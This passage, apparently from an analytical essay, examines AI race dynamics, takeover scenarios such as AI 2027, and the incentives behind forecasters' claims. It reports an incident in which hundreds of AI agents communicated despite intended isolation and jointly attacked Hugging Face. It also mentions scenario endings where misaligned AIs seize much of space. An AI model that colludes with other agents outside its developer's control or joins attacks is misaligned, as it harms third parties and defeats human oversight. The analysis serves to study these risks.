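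Faster progress can either widen or narrow a lead. If the leading company works at twice its rival's pace for six months, its lead grows by as much progress as the rival makes in that time. If both double their pace, a gap that used to take three months to close takes six weeks. METR's estimate covers a single company, so it can't show which of these is happening.

The speed of AI progress also matters before AI takes over research completely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence might develop slowly even after human-level AI arrives, which would give states and societies time to adapt. It also warns that uneven growth and fear of being overtaken have long been seen as causes of war. Fast progress could therefore cause a conflict well before anyone has a large enough advantage to win it.

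An incident in the summer of 2026 bears on whether many copies of an AI act as one. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a cybersecurity test, though they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents can evidently cooperate without their developer's approval. But about 500 didn't take part, so it would be wrong to count all 1,200 as a single agent.

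The totals don't show how much the agents influenced one another. If each had decided separately, with a 58 percent chance of joining, about 700 would still have joined. Telling the difference would take many such incidents. Nearly the same share would join every time if the agents decided separately, whereas sometimes almost none and sometimes almost all would join if their decisions were closely linked.

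All of these agents also came from one company, so they don't show whether an American AI would cooperate with a Chinese one. A binding deal also requires more than joining an attack does, because one side gives something up now and has to trust the other to do its part later. The case for or against AIs being able to make such deals still rests mostly on arguments. Goldstein expects bargaining between humans and AIs to fail partly because AI abilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyze information differently. All three problems might be easier for two AIs to overcome, and the scenario in *AI 2027* depends on this.

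### From assumptions to worldview

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner, Amodei, and Hendrycks and his co-authors on the idea that powerful AI could give its owner a decisive advantage. They share that assumption, but it doesn't determine whether someone wants to win the race or prevent it. Aschenbrenner wants an American-led coalition to get the advantage first, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to deter one another from trying.

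The AI Futures Project is a useful test case because overlapping groups of its members wrote several endings. In one, humanity dies out. In others, a committee rules, misaligned AIs take three quarters of space, or many governments share power under a treaty. The number of powers changed with the question the members were asking, but their belief that AI is hard to align and could improve very quickly stayed much the same. That belief is therefore a better guide to how they think the world works than the number of powers in any one ending.

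The blogger who objected that only American AI is ever aligned in *AI 2027* inferred a bias that its writers don't state. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed to predict accurately, but writers can have biases they would deny. Still, Plan A would keep the United States and China level with each other, which is evidence against the idea that the AI Futures Project equates safety with an American victory.

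Hanson's beliefs are easier to infer. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and again in a book eight years later, he argued that innovations spread. The two works differ in genre and audience, so he almost certainly believes it. We can infer less from his assumption of light regulation, which he made partly for simplicity and which doesn't prove that he wants an unregulated world.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Amodei's idea that a temporary lead could become a durable one, along with a pitch deck in which Anthropic called its planned model a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". Investors like to hear that a leader will stay ahead, and so do officials who worry about China. Amodei may well believe it, but he would have reason to say it either way, so his repeating it is weaker evidence. His call for tests that could block Anthropic's own models is more informative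 because it could cost the company money, although strict rules might cost smaller competitors more.

The AI Futures Project has an interest in defending *AI 2027*, its best-known scenario, because its reputation rests heavily on it. Yet its members published later dates when they thought the evidence supported them, and moved back to 2027 only after METR's estimate. They would have had little reason to publish the later dates if they mainly wanted to defend the scenario. This suggests that they mean what they say about timing, but it doesn't show who they would like to see in charge.
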